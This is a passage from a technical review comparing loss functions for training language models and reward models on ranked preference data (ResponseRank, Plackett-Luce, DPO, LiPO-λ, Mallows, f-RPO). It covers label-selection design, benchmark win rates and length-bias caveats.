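Labels also provide more information if they record how strong each preference was. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers this from signals that cost little or nothing to collect, such as how long the annotator took to decide. A quick choice often means a strong preference. Some annotators are faster than others, so the method compares times only within a group, such as the choices of one annotator.

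Within each group, ResponseRank sorts the comparisons from strongest to weakest and fits the order with Plackett-Luce. The items in the ranking are comparisons, and the score of a comparison is the reward gap between its winner and its loser, dᵢ = r(winner) − r(loser). An extra item with a fixed score of zero always comes last, which pushes every gap to be positive. For m comparisons, the probability of the order is

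$$\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{e^{d_i}}{1 + \sum_{j=i}^{m} e^{d_j}}$$

With one comparison, this probability is σ(d₁), the Bradley-Terry model, so a developer can mix in data without a strength signal. With two comparisons whose gaps are 2 and 1, the probability is 0.486 if the annotator answered the first faster and 0.216 if they answered the second faster. Bradley-Terry would give both cases the same probability. As with any Plackett-Luce ranking, all the comparisons in a group must be in the same training batch.

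On synthetic data with simulated response times, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's performance using 61% to 83% of the comparisons. Real response times did not help on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between language-model responses, perhaps because the recorded times included the time annotators spent answering other questions. Using annotators' ratings of whether a preference was slight or clear raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

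Agreement between annotators worked better. It raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by three points, and the method matched Bradley-Terry with about 30% fewer pairs. But each MultiPref pair has four annotations, so 70 pairs take 280 judgements, compared with 100 judgements for 100 pairs labelled once. The method therefore saves labelling only for a developer who would collect several labels per pair anyway.

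### Choosing which lists to label

A list isn't worth an annotator's time if the current reward model already separates the responses clearly and correctly, because the ranking will only confirm the model's predictions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes choosing what to label as an experimental design problem, in which a developer with a limited budget must decide which comparisons to request and from which annotators.

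Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, worked this out for Plackett-Luce rankings of K items from a larger pool of N. They use a D-optimal design, which divides the labelling budget among the possible lists so as to maximise

$$\log\det\Big(\sum_S w_S\, I_S\Big)$$

where w_S is the share of the budget that goes to list S and I_S is the Fisher information from ranking it. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible parameter values. The difficulty is the number of lists. A pool of 100 responses contains about 3.9 million lists of four, and a standard method, the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, searches all of them at each step for the one that would raise the objective fastest. Thekumparampil and colleagues search only a random sample at each step.

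*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) starts with existing lists, such as the candidate responses to each of many prompts, and gives a method for choosing which lists people should rate or rank. This is closer to the situation of a developer who has generated responses to 100,000 prompts and can afford labels for 5,000.

These designs are easiest to justify when the reward is linear in fixed features. A network's features change as it trains, so the calculation is only a local approximation. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) adds that earlier designs mainly guard against the worst case and don't adapt to how hard a particular problem is. It proposes an adaptive design, but for pairs. For lists, Lee and colleagues' simulation suggests that choosing what to label can matter far more than choosing between Plackett-Luce and pairs.

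## What direct comparisons of the objectives show

A direct comparison should train the same model on the same ranked lists and change only the loss. Few published experiments do this fully. Some give the pairwise loss two responses per prompt and the ranking loss five. Others use the same settings for every loss, even though those settings suit some losses better, or test the trained models in a way that favours long answers.

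### Seven losses on the same lists

In 2024, Liu and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model with seven losses on lists of eight responses, using Reddit posts to summarise and Anthropic's dialogues. An 11-billion-parameter reward model ranked the lists. Every loss had the same learning rate, batch size and β (0.05), and the pairwise losses used all the pairs in each list. Google's PaLM 2 then compared the trained models' answers with the reference answers from supervised training. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with an 11-billion-parameter policy for three of the losses. The win rates were:

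| Loss | Summaries, 770M | Dialogue, 770M | Summaries, 11B | Dialogue, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% | 82.4% | 68.8% |
| Plackett-Luce | 67.1% | 43.3% | 82.0% | 68.8% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 47.9% | 83.8% | 69.8% |
| Pairwise hinge (SLiC) | 67.2% | 42.1% | – | – |
| Softmax (NCE) | 58.6% | 28.9% | – | – |

Each figure has a 95% confidence interval of about one point either way, so Plackett-Luce and all-pairs DPO were level in three of the four columns. The exception is dialogue with the small model, where DPO led by 1.5 points, but that lead disappeared with the larger model. Liu and colleagues say Plackett-Luce failed to beat DPO because it orders responses strictly, whatever their labels. But DPO also ignores the label values, and the two methods' results hardly differ.

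LiPO-λ scored highest in every column. Its lead over DPO was 3.1 points on dialogue with the small model and between 1.0 and 1.4 points elsewhere, which is close to the margin of error. It also used more information, because it weights pairs by how far apart their labels are.

The softmax loss also uses the label values, and it did badly. Liu and colleagues suggest that it suits sparse labels, such as clicks, and not lists in which every response is plausible. In such lists, the target is spread across many responses. The labels in a list of eight add up to about 4, so even a response that is certain to beat all the others, with a label of 0.94, has a target share of only 23%. If the reward model is certain of the whole order, the loss is lowest when the best response scores 0.14 points above the second. With β at 0.05, the ratio of new to old probability is then only about 17 times as large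 for the best response as for the second. The DPO and Plackett-Luce losses, by contrast, keep falling as the gap widens. A smaller β would have let the softmax loss change the model more, so using one β for all seven losses probably put it at a disadvantage.

Liu and colleagues also showed people one answer from each of the three main methods and asked them to pick the best. On summaries, people chose LiPO-λ 40% of the time, DPO 19% and Plackett-Luce 16%, with no clear choice in the rest. On dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. A three-way choice can exaggerate a lead if two methods produce similar answers, because people who prefer that kind of answer split their votes. The raters' quality scores, on a scale from one to five, were much closer. On summaries, LiPO-λ averaged 3.80, Plackett-Luce 3.67 and DPO 3.63.

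The same reward model ranked the training lists and selected which checkpoint of each run to test. With this reward model as the judge, the small model's win rates on summaries were 88.5% for DPO and 90.6% for LiPO-λ, far above the rates with PaLM 2 as the judge. A method that exploits the reward model's mistakes would do well on that measure, so the PaLM 2 and human results are better evidence.

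### Plain and length-controlled win rates

Tang and Feng ran a larger comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model wrote five responses to each of about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and an eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model ranked them. GPT-4.1-mini judged the trained models' responses against those of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, those of an older GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, and the dataset's preferred responses on 1,961 held-out UltraFeedback prompts.

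| Loss and training data | AlpacaEval, plain | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.4% | 24.8% | 23.6% | 42.5% |
| DPO, best against worst | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 62.4% |
| DPO, all pairs from the top two | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 52.0% |
| Plackett-Luce, best only | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% | 64.6% |
| Plackett-Luce, top two | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% | 64.0% |
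| Smoothed Mallows, best against worst | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% | 66.3% |
| Smoothed Mallows, top two | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 68.9% |

On AlpacaEval, the Mallows loss with the top two ranked beat ordinary DPO by 12.8 points in raw win rate, but by only 0.7 points (standard error about 0.4) after correction for length. The same correction moved Plackett-Luce on the top two from 7.5 points ahead of DPO to 1.1 points behind. Most of the advantage therefore came from longer answers, or from something correlated with length. SimPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 44.2%. It is a pairwise method that scores a response by its average log-probability per token and has no reference policy.

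The Arena-Hard and UltraFeedback win rates are not adjusted for length, so length may have inflated them too. When Tang and Feng repeated Arena-Hard with GPT-5-mini as the judge, the order of the methods changed and Mallows's 4.6-point lead over DPO disappeared. DPO won 25.9%, Mallows on the top two 25.8% and Plackett-Luce on the top two 24.9%.

Results on other models were mixed. On Gemma-2-9B, the Mallows loss was 3.7 points ahead of DPO on the plain AlpacaEval win rate but 2.4 points behind on the corrected one. On Mistral-7B, it stayed ahead after the correction, at 29.6% against DPO's 23.3%, but the two were level on Arena-Hard. These tests did not include Plackett-Luce.

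### How much of the gain comes from the ranking

Two rows of the table use the same pairs, the best and worst of five responses, and differ only in the loss. On those pairs, replacing DPO with the Mallows loss raised the plain AlpacaEval win rate by 8.5 points. Two-thirds of the 12.8-point lead therefore came from the bounded penalty and the prompt weights, and required no ranking beyond a single pair. This gain also disappears with length control, where the Mallows loss was 1.9 points behind DPO.

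The two Plackett-Luce rows both use all five responses, so the difference between them shows the effect of ranking a second response. Tang and Feng conclude that ranking the top two generally works better than naming only the best. This was true for the Mallows loss, but for Plackett-Luce, ranking the second response slightly lowered three of the four win rates and raised Arena-Hard by 0.2 points.

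With the same top-two rankings as training data, the Mallows loss beat Plackett-Luce on every measure that GPT-4.1-mini judged, including the length-controlled one, where it led by 1.8 points. Both took 3.5 hours to train. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, Mallows led by 0.9 points on Arena-Hard, well within the margin of error.

DPO on all pairs did worst of the trained models in the table. Its length-controlled win rate was eight points below that of DPO on a single pair, even though it used more of the ranking. Splitting a ranking into pairs loses far too little information to explain this, and lost information could not make seven pairs worse than one. Repetition, which made InstructGPT's reward model overfit, is a more likely cause. The best response appears in four of the seven pairs, so training on them as separate records can update the model on it four times in one pass. The low score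 is therefore weak evidence against splitting a ranking into pairs, and mainly evidence against training on the pairs as if they were unrelated.

### Pairwise baselines with fewer responses

Wu and colleagues' robustness study also compares DPO with Plackett-Luce on uncorrupted rankings. These come from UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, each scored by a judge model. The measure is again Kendall's tau on held-out prompts.

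| Model | DPO, one pair | Plackett-Luce, four responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.239 | 0.251 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.298 | 0.288 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.333 | 0.390 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.316 | 0.362 |

Plackett-Luce did better than DPO on one of the two small models and worse on the other, and both gaps are smaller than the differences between repeated runs in the same study. Plackett-Luce did better on both larger models. On Qwen3-8B, it put about 68% of pairs in the right order, compared with about 66% for DPO.

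The DPO baseline was trained on only two of the four responses, so the results don't establish that larger models make better use of a ranking. Splitting a ranking of four into all its pairs keeps about 94% of the information, so training DPO on every pair could have given it nearly all of Plackett-Luce's advantage. The experiment supports using all four responses, but it can't show that using them requires a Plackett-Luce loss.

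Chance may also account for part of the gap. When Wu and colleagues swapped the closest neighbours in 40% of the training rankings for Qwen2.5-7B, DPO's tau rose from 0.333 to 0.365, only 0.003 behind Plackett-Luce with the same labels. Adding errors to the labels should not improve a model, so the rise probably reflects variation between runs.

The differences were smaller on RewardBench, an outside test of whether a model scores the better of two responses higher. For Qwen3-0.6B, Plackett-Luce averaged 61.2% and DPO 61.1%. For Qwen3-8B, Plackett-Luce averaged 62.0% and DPO 60.9%.

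### Equal steps and a shared learning rate

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* trains DPO and PL-DPO for the same number of optimisation steps. A Skywork reward model ranked the 1,675 training lists, each with five responses. Each step used 16 lists for the ranking losses and 160 pairs for DPO. Sixteen lists of five contain 160 pairs, so the settings are consistent with DPO training on every pair once while PL-DPO trains on every list once. This removes the usual imbalance between steps and examples. The figures below are Spearman correlations with the same reward model's order on 369 test lists, averaged over five training runs.

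| Loss | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| PL-DPO | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

PL-DPO beat DPO on all three models. The difference was several times the standard error across runs on the 0.5-billion and seven-billion-parameter models, but only about the size of that error on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The gains were small. After PL-DPO training, the seven-billion-parameter model ordered 68.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 67.9% before any preference training.

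Both f-RPO losses, reverse KL and total variation, did much better on this measure, but they were not always better at identifying the best response. On the 7-billion-parameter model, PL-DPO identified the top response in 30.5% of lists, compared with 29.8% for reverse KL, 28.4% for total variation and 29.3% for the untrained model.

The test may favour losses that change the model more. All of these losses train the implicit reward, but the test ranks responses by the trained model's average log-probability per token, and that ranking still depends heavily on the probabilities the reference policy gave them. If two losses ordered responses equally well by implicit reward, the one that moved the model further from its starting point would still get the higher correlation.

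The first steps of training suggest that this matters. When all implicit rewards are zero, the pushes on a list of five, scaled so that the best response gets 1, are:

| Loss | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −1 |
| PL-DPO | 1 | 0.69 | 0.27 | −0.35 | −1.60 |
| f-RPO, both versions | 1 | 0.65 | 0.18 | −0.47 | −1.36 |

PL-DPO and the two f-RPO losses start in almost the same direction, so the gap between them must open later or come from the size of the steps. The reverse-KL loss, for example, pushes the last response down with the same force however unlikely it has become, while PL-DPO's push weakens once that response is clearly last. Every run used a learning rate of 0.00005 and lasted only about 105 steps. A higher rate or a longer run might have closed part of the gap for PL-DPO. Tuning each loss separately would show whether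 this is true.

### Models that could not yet answer questions

The same experiment also measured win rates on AlpacaEval, with each model's untrained version as the opponent and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. It compared only the ranking losses.

| Loss | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-DPO | 56.5% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 48.6% |
| Mallows | 58.8% | 61.7% | 83.2% | 50.8% |
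| f-RPO, total variation | 81.2% | 65.8% | 94.8% | 55.3% |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 70.1% | 69.1% | 88.3% | 51.2% |

These gaps are less decisive than they look because the models were base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. Sample answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model show the effect of this lack of training. When asked which breed of dog is smallest, the PL-DPO version repeated the question and then a single token until it reached the length limit, while both f-RPO versions named the Chihuahua.

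The win rates therefore largely measure how quickly each loss turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions. Developers normally do this with supervised training before they use preferences. PL-DPO has no term that directly teaches the model to imitate good answers, and the plain ranking loss in Song and colleagues' experiments depended heavily on one. The results are useful to someone who wants to skip the supervised stage, but much less informative about Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which could already answer questions before Tang and Feng trained it.

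The Mallows loss beat PL-DPO on all four models, by 2 to 14 points. Tang and Feng found the same order on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the evidence covers both base and instruction-tuned models, at least for plain win rates.

### A matched test on robots

Katkuri and colleagues compared Plackett-Luce with all-pairs splitting under more closely matched conditions than most language-model studies use. In both conditions, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked three, four or five camera images of a simulated robot arm, with the same number of calls and the same random sampling of images. Only the reward model's loss differed. They found no significant difference in the robots' success rates.

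Their summary is more favourable to Plackett-Luce. In each of the three tasks, at least one list size matched or beat the other methods, and the best setting reached an average success rate of 86%. Picking the best of three list sizes overstates any method's performance when the results are this noisy. If all three sizes were equally good and each average had a standard error of 22 points, the highest of the three would exceed the true rate by about 19 points on average.

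The data also differed, because each robot learns from its own attempts. Two robots with different reward models soon collect different images, so the judge ranks different lists. The reward model also scores images directly, which avoids the problem of a language model losing probability on its best response. A loss that works well for this reward model could therefore still fail when used to train a language model directly.

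### Who made the rankings

Software produced almost all of these rankings. Tang and Feng used the same Skywork reward model as the f-RPO experiment, so any bias in that model affects both results. The model ranks responses by fixed scores, so the argument that the full likelihood extracts more information from a noisy judge doesn't apply directly to these experiments.

Of these comparisons, only the one by Liu and colleagues used human rankings. They used 2,600 prompts from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, and people had ranked three responses to each prompt. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the trained model's answer beat the response people had ranked first 25.5% of the time for DPO, 23.5% for Plackett-Luce and 27.1% for LiPO-λ. The test had 155 prompts, so the two-point gap between DPO and Plackett-Luce amounts to three prompts. Each win rate has a standard error of about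 3.5 points, so the test is too small to separate the three losses.

### The cleanest comparison

Liu and colleagues' 2024 experiment is the cleanest comparison of Plackett-Luce with a pairwise loss. Both losses used the same eight responses, score, β, learning rate and batch size, and the pairwise loss used every pair. Sharing these settings is less of a problem for DPO and Plackett-Luce than for the softmax loss, because the first two keep widening the gaps between scores. The experiment also covered two tasks and two model sizes, and used a judge that had not ranked the data. Its main weaknesses are its age and its use of win rates that don't correct for length. The f-RPO experiment used newer models and five runs per loss, but the small advantage it found for PL-DPO depends on a less direct measure.

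Tang and Feng's top-two rows give the cleanest comparison between Mallows and Plackett-Luce, because the lists, the number of ranked places and the training time all match. One more run in that setting, training DPO on all seven pairs from each top-two ranking in the same update, would also give a modern test of splitting rankings into pairs. Its length-controlled win rate could be compared with the 40.1% for Plackett-Luce.
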